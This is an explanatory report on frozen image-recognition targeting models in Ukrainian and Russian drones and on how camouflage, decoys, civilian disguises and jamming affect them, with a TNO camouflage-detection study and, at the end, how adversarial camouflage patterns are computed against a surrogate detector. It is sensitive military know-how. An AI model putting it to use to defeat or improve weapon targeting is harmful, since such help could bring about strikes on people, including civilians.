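# Camouflage, decoys and jamming against frozen targeting models, and how long such models stay effective

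## What is a frozen targeting model, and why is it frozen?

A targeting model is image-recognition software that a drone or missile uses to find, recognise or follow a target in the pictures from its own camera. Its makers train it on a large collection of example images, which sets its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds to an image. They then copy it onto the weapon's onboard computer. The model is called frozen because its parameters no longer change after that. A frozen model can steer a drone into a moving truck, but it learns nothing from the flight. If an opponent finds a paint scheme, a net or a dummy that makes the model fail, the model fails in the same way on every drone that carries it until the makers replace it.

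Much of the public evidence on such models in combat comes from the war in Ukraine. Both armies rely on FPV (first-person-view) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by live video and that usually explode on impact. Ukraine's forces received 3 million of them in 2025, according to an arms-industry representative in RBC-Ukraine's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль*, and the country's factories could build more than 8 million a year.

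The weak point of an FPV drone is its radio link. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment to disrupt signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies). Hills and buildings also cut the signal, and the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. Pilots therefore tend to lose control on the final approach to the target, when they need it most, so developers built onboard guidance to cover that stretch.

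### One attack, from launch to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives the clearest public description of a complete flight, a test outside Kyiv that its reporter watched. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes TFL-1, a module consisting of a camera and a small computer that takes over an FPV drone for the last 500 metres. In the test, a pilot flew the drone with a control stick, looked for a target on his monitor and chose a dilapidated car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When the screen flashed red to show that the module had locked on, he let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car.

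A person did nearly all the work until the lock, and the software did nearly all of it afterward. CSIS, which saw an earlier demonstration, describes the mechanism in more detail. The pilot flips a switch and a red square closes around the target. One algorithm follows the target's movement through the video while another manages the flight, and a separate neural network keeps refining the target's outline as the vehicle moves.

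The software's share of the job differs from one system to another, and it is easiest to compare them stage by stage.

| Stage | Operator-locked tracking | Automatic target recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The pilot flies the drone to the area; software may hold course through jamming | The drone flies towards an assigned area, with or without a pilot |
| Search | The pilot scans the video | The software scans the video |
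| Recognition | The pilot decides what the object is | The software assigns the object to a learned class |
| Lock | The pilot marks the object | The software marks it, and a person may confirm |
| Final approach | The software steers | The software steers |

Drones can navigate without recognising anything. VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed zone. Long-range drones work out where they are by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain images. This matching can fail in its own ways, but it does not depend on vehicles or their paint.

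The software is most useful during the final approach. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian account of New York Times reporting, describes a Ukrainian attack on a Russian drone team that had moved into abandoned warehouses. Jamming stopped a pilot's two attempts with ordinary FPV drones. Another pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a company led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, selected the target and pressed a button. The link failed during the approach, but the drone carried on, and a second drone filmed it hitting the building. It remained unknown whether the strike hurt anyone inside.

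The systems CSIS examined had limited precision. Operators spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where its armour is thinnest.

### What the guidance adds

CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous guidance and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. These figures came from interviewees in Ukrainian military organisations and drone companies, not from measurements by CSIS. Several interviewees agreed that the figures were right, but some of the companies sell the guidance. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, which is true only if the starting rate is 20 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the gain is seven to eight times.

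The baseline also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Compared with those pilots, the advantage shrinks to roughly a doubling.

The claims of the maker, The Fourth Law, cover a similar range. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* reports the company's claim of 2 to 5 times as many successful missions for 10 to 20 per cent more cost. In a later article by Litnarovych, the company's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, claims 2 to 4 times.

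RBC-Ukraine reports that a guidance module hit its target in all of its first ten test launches. A pilot of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade then said that roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes had succeeded. Twenty strikes are too few to establish a rate (a true figure anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent would fit them), and these were a unit's first attempts with a new tool. Still, the lower combat result leads me to read 70 to 80 per cent as what the guidance achieves in good conditions.

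All these figures describe the last part of the flight, after someone has confirmed the target. They don't measure how often software that searches on its own overlooks a vehicle or picks the wrong one.

### Tracking a chosen object and recognising a class of objects

In operator-locked tracking, the pilot can pick anything on the screen, such as a soldier, a bunker or an air-defence launcher, and the drone keeps heading for it after the connection falters. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this with the focus tracking in any decent digital camera. A simple tracker of this kind looks for the same patch of the image in each new frame and has no category "truck". New paint on a truck therefore doesn't affect the tracking if the pilot can still recognise the truck. The tracker only needs the object to keep looking the same until impact.

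Automatic target recognition is a harder task for software, and CSIS breaks it into three steps: detecting something of interest in the scanned area, classifying it, and tracking it. Classification depends on learned classes. ZIR, a Ukrainian product, comes with a model that its makers trained on open-source data to identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, and it locks on from a kilometre away. Such a model compares the camera image with its training images. It is therefore the more vulnerable of the two to changes in appearance, since a painted truck may no longer resemble the trucks it was trained on.

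CSIS says AI recognition can pick out decoys and camouflaged vehicles that a human observer would miss. But it also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition, and notes that engineers must keep retraining their models on fresh footage to cope. Both can be true at different times, since a model may beat a tired operator on the kinds of camouflage in its training images and do badly on the kinds that appear a month later.

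Real products combine the two kinds of guidance. A tracker that follows pixels alone can lose a vehicle as it drives through shadow or behind a row of trees. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that holding the target through such changes was among the biggest improvements in his software, TFL-1. It does this with a neural network trained on hours of combat footage, which recognises vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. The pilot chooses the target, and the learned classes help the software keep tracking it. An unfamiliar appearance could in principle make tracking less reliable, though it would affect a system that has to find the vehicle itself much more.

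Target locks can fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3, a larger attack drone, locks onto an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last minute into a pile of debris. The footage does not show why.

### Which kind is in use at the end of 2026

In that paper, dated June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. It found that drones with machine vision could hold on to a target but needed a person to tell targets apart. After almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw". His drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Both armies had turned to fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable and so have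 no radio signal to jam. CSIS figures support the conclusion about scale. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all types.

Operator-locked tracking had become much more common by the autumn of 2026. In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy announced that its ten-inch FPV drone, one of the most common at the front, would come with TFL-1 as standard. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) gives the price as 18,500 hryvnias, which it converts to about $450. Dozens of Ukrainian units now fly The Fourth Law's own drone, according to NPR, and the Kyiv Independent describes this kind of targeting as fairly standard issue on FPV drones. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) cites defence ministry figures of more than 200 companies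 making AI drones and more than 70 types of AI or machine-vision system in use against Russian targets.

The ministry also ran a trial in September 2026 with Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven makers managed two hits in three attempts at this task, which the 2025 manufacturer had found too hard. The test was not demanding, since a module that hits half the time would pass it half the time.

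The wording doesn't make clear how much searching the software did, and a single expected vehicle on a test range is easy to find. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, also reports a tenfold rise in AI-guided hits since January. That rise is hard to assess without the starting number, and the ministry added that the technology "needs to be scaled up".

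Fibre-optic cable remains a strong competitor. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are fibre-optic, up from about a fifth.

Evidence for automatic target recognition in combat is thinner and mostly concerns the Hornet, a longer-range attack drone from Schmidt's company. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays a BBC report that the Hornet finds and tracks targets by itself after being launched towards an area. Nick Brown of the defence-intelligence firm Janes told the BBC that the Hornet's makers had trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, and that Ukraine could launch hundreds of the drones at a rough area more than 100 miles away.

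Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* summarises, in Bulgarian, a Business Insider account in which a drone specialist in Ukraine's 413th regiment described the Hornet differently. He said the drone connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and its target lock matters because steep dives sometimes break that connection. People still largely choose the targets. The two accounts may describe two ways of using the same drone, but neither covers how often crews use each.

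In May 2025, the Institute for the Study of War noted claims that small groups of Russian drones were selecting targets with no operator to approve the strike. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a clearer but more artificial case, a demonstration in Sweden in which a drone chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn.

Operator-locked tracking is widely used, while automatic recognition has a smaller role, mainly in strikes on supply vehicles far behind the front. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told the Kyiv Independent that current models can tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

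### Training, the confidence threshold and two kinds of error

A recognition model learns from footage in which people have marked and named each object. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters step by step until its answers match these labels as often as possible. The model's quality depends heavily on which images are used. CSIS says a Ukrainian defence ministry team called Avengers wrote common labelling rules, covering things like image resolution and season, because both volunteers and private companies were labelling footage. The collection now includes more than 6 million detections of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other objects, from daylight and thermal cameras, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Bondar cautions that most Ukrainian drone footage comes from cheap analogue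 cameras.

Avengers also checks trained models on a separate set of images that are not in the training set. For a given Russian tank, these include pictures of it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. This check can measure how a model performs against disguises its makers already know about, but not against one that nobody has photographed yet.

In use, the model gives each candidate object a score, typically between 0 and 1, for a class such as "truck". The system treats the object as a target only if the score reaches a set value, the confidence threshold. A miss is a real target that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is any other object whose score reaches it.

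Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 100 trucks and 900 other objects, such as sheds, haystacks and wrecks.

| Threshold | Trucks detected | Misses | False alarms | Share of detections that are trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 27 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 3 | 95% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the system finds nearly every truck, but about half of its detections are something else. At 0.8, its truck reports are almost always right, but it misses 40 trucks. No threshold removes both errors; that takes a better model or a clearer picture.

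The results in the table depend on how common trucks are. If 90 of the trucks are removed and the 900 other objects remain, the same model at a threshold of 0.5 finds eight or nine trucks and still raises 27 false alarms, so about three out of four detections are wrong. A drone searching a large, mostly empty area has the same problem. An operator can dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the screen, but without an operator, a false alarm can mean losing the drone or killing whoever is in the wrong vehicle.

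Camouflage paint that lowers the scores of real trucks makes the model miss more of them without removing any false alarms. The makers can lower the threshold to detect those trucks again without retraining the model, but this causes more false alarms.

### Why the makers freeze the model

A frozen recognition system cannot learn in flight, even in a war where appearances change all the time. CSIS writes of machine learning that lets a system learn from each operation and improve, but that improvement happens between flights, when engineers retrain the model on new footage and issue a new version. Makers' software releases can follow one another quickly. The Institute for the Study of War similarly says that these models do pre-trained tasks and need people to adjust them for new conditions. Several practical obstacles prevent the models from learning in flight.

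The most obvious reason the model is frozen is the radio link. Onboard guidance exists because the link fails near the target, so a model that depended on it for corrections would lose them where they mattered most. By contrast, Zvook, a network that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, uses listening stations that stay in place on the ground and can wait for an upgrade. When a new type of weapon appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then upgrades all the stations remotely.

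The drone's computer is also too weak to train the model. CSIS gives the price of The Fourth Law's module as $50 to $100, camera included. Running a recognition model on live video already strains cheap hardware, because it has to process 30 or more frames a second, each with many pixels. Training takes far more computation, because the computer has to go through many stored images repeatedly and correct the parameters each time. Ukrainian developers train small models on small sets of images so that the models can run on these chips.

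Even with a much stronger computer, the model would have nothing reliable to learn from, because learning needs labels and nobody is there to supply them in flight. If the model treated its own guesses as correct, it would only reinforce its mistakes. After mistaking a haystack for a truck, for example, it would become more confident that haystacks are trucks. The result of the strike would be the most useful label, but the drone is destroyed in the strike, leaving only video transmitted before impact or film from another drone, as in the Bumblebee attack. Misses leave even less evidence. If a drone flies over a covered truck without reacting, there may be no sign afterwards that a truck was there.

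The remaining reason for freezing a model is trust in the weapon. The six manufacturers that passed the Brave1 trial received procurement recommendations based on the modules they brought to the range. If the drones then kept changing their own parameters, they would each soon run a slightly different, untested model, and the makers could learn little about the others from a fault in one. Freezing keeps the fielded version identical to the tested one, but it also lets an opponent who captures a drone, or watches enough attacks, study a model that does not change.

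## Why does a trained model miss a vehicle that has been repainted or covered?

A frozen model does well on images that resemble its training images. When the images it is used on differ from those in some consistent way, engineers call the difference distribution shift. Snow, dusk or a new camera can cause it, and camouflage causes it deliberately, sometimes for only the cost of some paint.

### How paint and covers lower the score

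Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a recognition model learns for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with a label such as "truck". A gradient is a change in brightness from one pixel to the next, which software can use to detect edges. For Russian vehicles in Ukraine, RFE/RL suggests, the obvious cues would include forest-green paint and the letter Z.

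Training strengthens any cue that helps to predict the label, even one that has little to do with the object. If nearly all the trucks in the footage are dark green, a model can do well by relying heavily on that color. Researchers call this a shortcut, a cue that works on the training images but fails elsewhere. Developers may not notice this reliance, because their test images often come from the same footage and also show green trucks.

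Suppose a model gives a plain truck a confidence score of 0.85, of which the outline contributes 0.30, the green paint 0.25, the wheels 0.20 and the road underneath 0.10. (Real networks do not add up cues this neatly.) New paint lowers the score to 0.60. A net alone, hiding the wheels and half of the outline, lowers it to 0.50. Paint and net together lower it to 0.25. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system still reports the painted truck and just barely reports the netted one, but it misses the truck with both. At a threshold of 0.8, it misses all three. The same disguise can therefore work against one drone and fail against another that runs the same model with a lower threshold.

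Paint can also add cues. Bold stripes put strong edges where no truck in the training images had any, so the model's response is hard to predict. It may still detect the truck with a lower score, classify it as something else, or miss it. Painting stripes does not require a copy of the model, whereas designers of computed patterns usually start with a detector they can test against.

### An experiment with 303 photographs

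Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research, measured the effect on military vehicles in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026). They trained a detector on photographs of vehicles without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

The training set held 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 classes of military vehicle. That is very few, but the team only had to adapt a detector, GroundingDINO, that had already been trained on large general image collections. The test set held 303 photographs from the web: 93 of vehicles under foliage, 141 under netting and 69 under multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide vehicles from other sensors, such as thermal cameras, as well as from the eye. The team found such photographs for only seven of the 15 classes, so it compared the results with 190 plain photographs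 of the same seven.

The score was mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct only if the software names the right class and draws a box that overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 10 by 10 and one sits 2 units to the side, they share 80 and cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. The calculation repeats the test with ten minimum overlaps, from 0.50 to 0.95, and this box would pass four of them. For each minimum, it also goes through every possible confidence threshold and summarises how the share of detections that are correct varies with the share of vehicles found. The mAP is the average of these results over all classes and minimum overlaps. A score of 57 does not mean that the detector found 57 per cent of the vehicles.

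The detector scored 86.6 on plain vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Scores varied by only about two points across three training runs with different random starting points, so chance in the training does not explain the drop of almost 30 points.

Foliage lowered the detector's score to 54.1, netting to 60.4 and multi-spectral camouflage to 75.4. (The overall score is not an average of these three, because the calculation ranks the detections from all 303 photographs together.) Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to shape. Branches and nets break up the silhouette and hide the edges the detector relies on, while multi-spectral camouflage changes the surface but leaves most of the contours in place.

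That explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The multi-spectral photographs cover only four classes, because the team found none of the T-90 tank or of the M109 and Panzerhaubitze 2000, two tracked howitzers that look rather alike. The detector therefore had fewer similar vehicles to confuse, which made the test easier. The test also used ordinary photographs, so it didn't measure how well multi-spectral camouflage defeats sensors other than the eye, which is the main reason for buying it.

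Most of the lost points probably come from misidentified vehicles rather than overlooked ones. The photographs are mostly close-ups in which the vehicle is clearly visible, and Stein and colleagues write that the main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. Six of the seven classes have a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks. If the detector calls a netted Leopard 2 an M1A2, it loses points, but a drone whose model has only the class "tank" would still attack the vehicle. The 30-point fall therefore likely overstates how well camouflage protects against a weapon that needs only broad classes.

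### Repairing the detector with generated pictures

The obvious remedy is to train on camouflaged vehicles, but photographs of them are scarce, so Stein and colleagues generated some. They gave two image generators, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, the 360 training photographs and written instructions to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage without changing the vehicle. This produced 1,080 new pictures, three for each original. The detector performed best when generated pictures made up 25 per cent of its training mixture, which meant showing it each real photograph nine times as often as each generated one.

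As a crude alternative, they drew evenly spaced black bars across the photographs at random angles, covering 20 to 40 per cent of each picture. The bars don't resemble real camouflage, but they force the detector to recognise a vehicle when only part of it is visible.

| Added to the real photographs | Plain vehicles | All camouflaged | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
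| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars, 25% | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux pictures, 25% | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen pictures, 25% | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Pictures from a specially tuned Qwen, 25% | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Pictures from a specially tuned Qwen, 50% | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

The pictures from Qwen raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 13 of the 30 lost points without any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The score on plain vehicles did not fall. The black bars recovered almost 6 points, so a good part of the gain came from practice with partly hidden vehicles.

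The repair did not help with every kind of camouflage. With Qwen's generated images, the detector gained 20 points on foliage and 14 on netting but lost more than 4 on multi-spectral camouflage, which it had handled fairly well before. Foliage and nets are common in Qwen's training photographs, whereas multi-spectral camouflage is a military speciality, and Qwen's version of it looked wrong.

The team then tuned Qwen on a small number of real examples. For multi-spectral camouflage, it used 14 photographs, each paired with a copy in which software had removed the camouflage. When pictures from the tuned generator made up half of the training mixture, the detector scored 79.8 on multi-spectral camouflage, the highest in the table. Its overall score on camouflaged vehicles was 64.9, well above the unrepaired detector's score but 5 points below that of the detector trained with untuned Qwen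 pictures.

Stein and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between specialising in one type of camouflage and coping with all of them. The share of generated images also matters. When images from the untuned Qwen made up half the mixture, the overall score fell further, to 61.5. At that share, tuning helped with netting and multi-spectral camouflage, but the larger proportion of generated images hurt performance on other types. Developers who test a targeting model only on the type of camouflage they have just improved it on would report a success, and could field a version that does worse on foliage than the best alternative.

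Generated pictures can also create a distribution shift. A detector trained only on Flux pictures scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on plain ones. According to Stein and colleagues, this is because the detector learned to use small flaws in the generated pictures as cues, and real photographs don't contain them.

### From close-up photographs to a drone's camera

The experiment has several limits, some of which Stein and colleagues point out. They used a single detector, and results may differ with others. The test set is small and uneven, with few examples of some vehicles under some kinds of camouflage. They picked the best version of each detector by its score on plain vehicles, which may not be the one that detects camouflaged vehicles best. The seven camouflaged classes included no trucks, and none of the vehicles had stripes.

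The viewpoint matters most for drones. If a drone's camera has 640 pixels across a view 60 degrees wide, each pixel covers about 90 centimetres at 500 metres, and a truck 8 metres long takes up about nine pixels. At 100 metres it takes up 44. In a close-up photograph taken from the ground, the detector can use the wheels, hatches and barrel, and can still recognise the vehicle when some of them are hidden. From far away it has few details to use, so a net could reduce detection more than it did in the experiment. Fine paintwork may blur into an even grey at that distance and have no effect.

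A drone also films continuously, which gives the software many chances to recognise a disguised vehicle. If the model had a 30 per cent chance of recognising a disguised truck in any one frame, and the frames were independent, it would have a 97 per cent chance of recognising the truck at least once in ten frames. The frames are not independent, because the truck has the same disguise in all of them. But the angle, distance and light change as the drone approaches, and one view may be enough. Scores on single photographs do not account for these repeated chances.

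### Tyres on bombers and aircraft painted on concrete

Russian forces were trying to confuse image-recognition software years before striped trucks appeared. From about August 2023, observers noticed old car tyres on the wings of parked Russian bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite photograph from 28 August that year shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and the top of its fuselage. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) recalls that his publication, The War Zone, was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that compare their camera's picture with a stored image of the target.

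In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the aircraft as an example in a discussion of AI. She said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top of its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation. Her remark supports the idea that tyres can disturb recognition software, but it doesn't establish how many missiles, if any, missed a bomber because of them.

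Tyres laid on an aircraft work the same way as a net over a vehicle. Seen from above, an aircraft has a very regular outline and smooth wings, and the tyres disrupt the smooth surface. Aircraft on a known airfield are also among the few targets that a long-range missile might look for with no person watching, so a disguise that would never fool a pilot could still be worthwhile there. According to Newdick, Russia gave warships based in Crimea unusual shading in the same period, also to break up their silhouettes.

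Painted silhouettes are meant to cause false alarms, whereas tyres are meant to make the software miss a real aircraft. RFE/RL reports that Russia painted the outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw incoming missiles onto empty concrete. If a model relies on the shape of an aircraft seen from above, a painted outline may be enough to trigger a detection.

### The striped trucks of May and June 2026

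In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes began to circulate on Telegram. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* (2026), an early report, covers a picture from the Ukrainian channel Exilenova+. On 1 June, Lenta.ru's *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026) reported that Russian soldiers had started experimenting with the pattern. According to the article, the stripes distort the truck's silhouette, so the drone's optics cannot match the truck to the target parameters stored on board.

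Newdick identified two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of mostly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. The white seemed to be painted over the standard dark green, perhaps with some black added. The patterns resemble dazzle, the geometric paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917. Dazzle made it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading through a periscope.

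Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, a drone Ukraine was using against supply vehicles. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), drawing on The Telegraph, reports that these attacks took place 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front line and quadrupled between February and May. The open-source group Tochnyi identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May alone. The Russian army therefore had a strong reason to try any cheap measure that might help.

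RFE/RL describes the Hornet's attack as "choose-and-forget". The operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it. Paint could make it harder for the software to detect a truck on its own, but it should do little once the operator has selected the truck. Bold stripes may even make the truck easier to track. Newdick likewise assumes that the paint is meant for the search phase and not for the final approach.

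Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the tactic may work better than many people realise, because the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution". De Cubber agreed that patterns missing from the drone's training data would certainly affect the detector. Neither had tested a Hornet, and the effect could range from a slightly lower detection score to a complete miss.

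Humphreys also expected any one paint job to work only briefly. Developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern and start the cycle again. RFE/RL saw a hint of that cycle in the swirling pattern. But Newdick's article of 1 June, published only days after the first photographs, shows both stripes and swirls, so a different painter may simply have painted the swirls.

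Brave1 did not deny that the paint had an effect. Its spokesperson told RFE/RL that the Russians were constantly testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was constantly adapting, but declined to give specifics. Brave1 also told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster, in an article that Infobae published in Spanish as *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026). Brave1 gave no figures for either claim.

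### Thermal cameras, human eyes and retraining

To work against a trained model, the zebra paint only has to make a truck look unlike the trucks in the training images. Commentators on both sides were sceptical. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, reports that one of the Russian bloggers who wrote about the paint thought it unlikely to affect the algorithms in modern attack drones. The Ukrainian analysts of Defense Express called the idea senseless, arguing that dazzle worked against the optical rangefinders of warships and that machine vision works on a different principle. They are right about the history, but the paint doesn't need to work the way dazzle did in 1917.

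A better objection is that stripes may not hide a vehicle from thermal cameras. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal imaging, which records the heat of engines and bodies. If a drone relies mainly on heat, stripes offer very little protection. Newdick agrees that infrared sensors may not have trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. Nick Reynolds of the London defence institute RUSI says the result depends on how the drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature or is used with thermal camouflage.

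None of them specifies which camera feeds the Hornet's recognition model. If it is the ordinary camera, stripes could still hide a truck from the software even while the truck shows up brightly in the thermal image.

Human operators are an even simpler obstacle to this kind of paint, because a person still recognises a zebra-striped truck as a truck and can spot it easily. Newdick points out that such paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, even through a sensor. Brave1 says that a human authorises every strike. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd unmanned systems regiment, as saying on Army TV on 3 June that his drones would hit the "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as".

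An operator watching video from one drone along a road will notice a striped truck at once. But RFE/RL notes that choose-and-forget drones could let one person oversee several at a time. That person can't study every picture and has to rely on the software to flag vehicles, so a truck it misses may pass unseen. Operators are more reliable at catching the software's false alarms than its misses. As drones multiply and software takes over more of the search, the paint should become more useful, unless the models improve at the same pace.

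Retraining can make the stripes a liability. Newdick notes that developers could teach a drone to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any striped vehicle would be Russian by default. The paint works only while striped trucks are rare in the training images, which limits how many trucks it can protect. Once the Russians paint many trucks, Ukrainian drones will film many of them, providing more images for training.

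The TNO results suggest that developers may not need to wait for all that footage. Stein and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance, though less than half, by training on pictures that a generator made from existing photographs. Even pictures with black bars across them helped, and these look a little like the striped trucks. Software can produce pictures of striped trucks in any number of patterns in the same way, before Russian soldiers think of them. Whether a model trained on such pictures would cope with real striped trucks is untested.

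Marijan warns that a model trained too hard on one pattern might start to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. De Cubber says military models have to stay tightly constrained, so that a model that has learned military buses does not extend the category to school buses. Broadening a model to make it harder to fool with paint also makes it more likely to pick out the wrong vehicle. This is an immediate problem for Ukrainian developers, because the trucks they target share the roads with civilians.

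The developers' effort may not be worthwhile either. Newdick recalls Moore's concern that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on such a problem and gain little once a new pattern arrives. Even a pattern that fools no drone could be worth painting if it keeps an engineering team busy for a week.

### Struck or spared

As of early October 2026, public reporting appears to contain no confirmed case of a drone hitting a striped truck or failing to target one because of its stripes. Kolesnyk's statement was a prediction, and the report of it shows no strike on a striped truck. Tochnyi's 130 strikes in May don't show whether the stripes work either, because most happened before the stripes appeared and there is no count of the trucks that got through.

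The evidence would be lopsided even if there were more of it, because Ukrainian units film and publish their hits, while a truck that the software overlooks produces no such video. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often drones attacked the striped and plain trucks they passed on the same roads. Ukraine might be able to do this with recorded flights, though it would have little reason to publish the answer.

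UNIAN's *И "зебра" не помогает* (2026) relays a Defense Express report on the nearest later case, a Ural-4320 army truck that residents of northern Crimea had spotted. A blue cab, an orange body and welded-on parts made it look like a civilian tipper truck. The soldier driving it wore civilian clothes, and only the black number plate showed that the truck was military. Unlike stripes, which make a vehicle match none of the classes a model has learned, these colours make it match the wrong one.

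According to Censor.NET's *Дронарі SIGNUM уразили замасковану російську вантажівку з боєприпасами для РСЗВ "Ураган"*, the SIGNUM battalion of Ukraine's 59th brigade destroyed a truck that the Russians had repainted in bright civilian colours to hide it from AI-guided drones. The truck was carrying rockets for an Uragan launcher, and they exploded. The battalion's operators spotted the truck, so the colours failed against people, but the case doesn't show whether they would have fooled the software.

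Defense Express says that disguising soldiers and army trucks as civilian breaks international humanitarian law and puts real civilians at risk, because a black number plate is hard to see from the air. The plate is also hard for a targeting model to detect, so retraining the model to recognise disguised orange tipper trucks as military will also make it more likely to flag genuine civilian ones.

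## Do patterns computed to fool a detector work outside the laboratory?

An adversarial pattern is a print or paint scheme computed to fool a detector. Researchers have been computing such patterns for years, on cars, clothing and flat panels, to find out how easily they can make a detector fail. No public evidence suggests that the Russian soldiers who painted stripes on their trucks chose them this way. In simulation, the best computed patterns hide most of the objects they cover. Far fewer experiments have used real objects, and their results disagree.

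### How the search works

The attacker starts with a detector they can run and examine freely, known as the surrogate. A program puts a texture on a three-dimensional model of a vehicle, renders it at many distances, from many directions and in different light, and records the detector's confidence score each time. It then adjusts the texture slightly to lower the average score, and repeats the whole process thousands of times.

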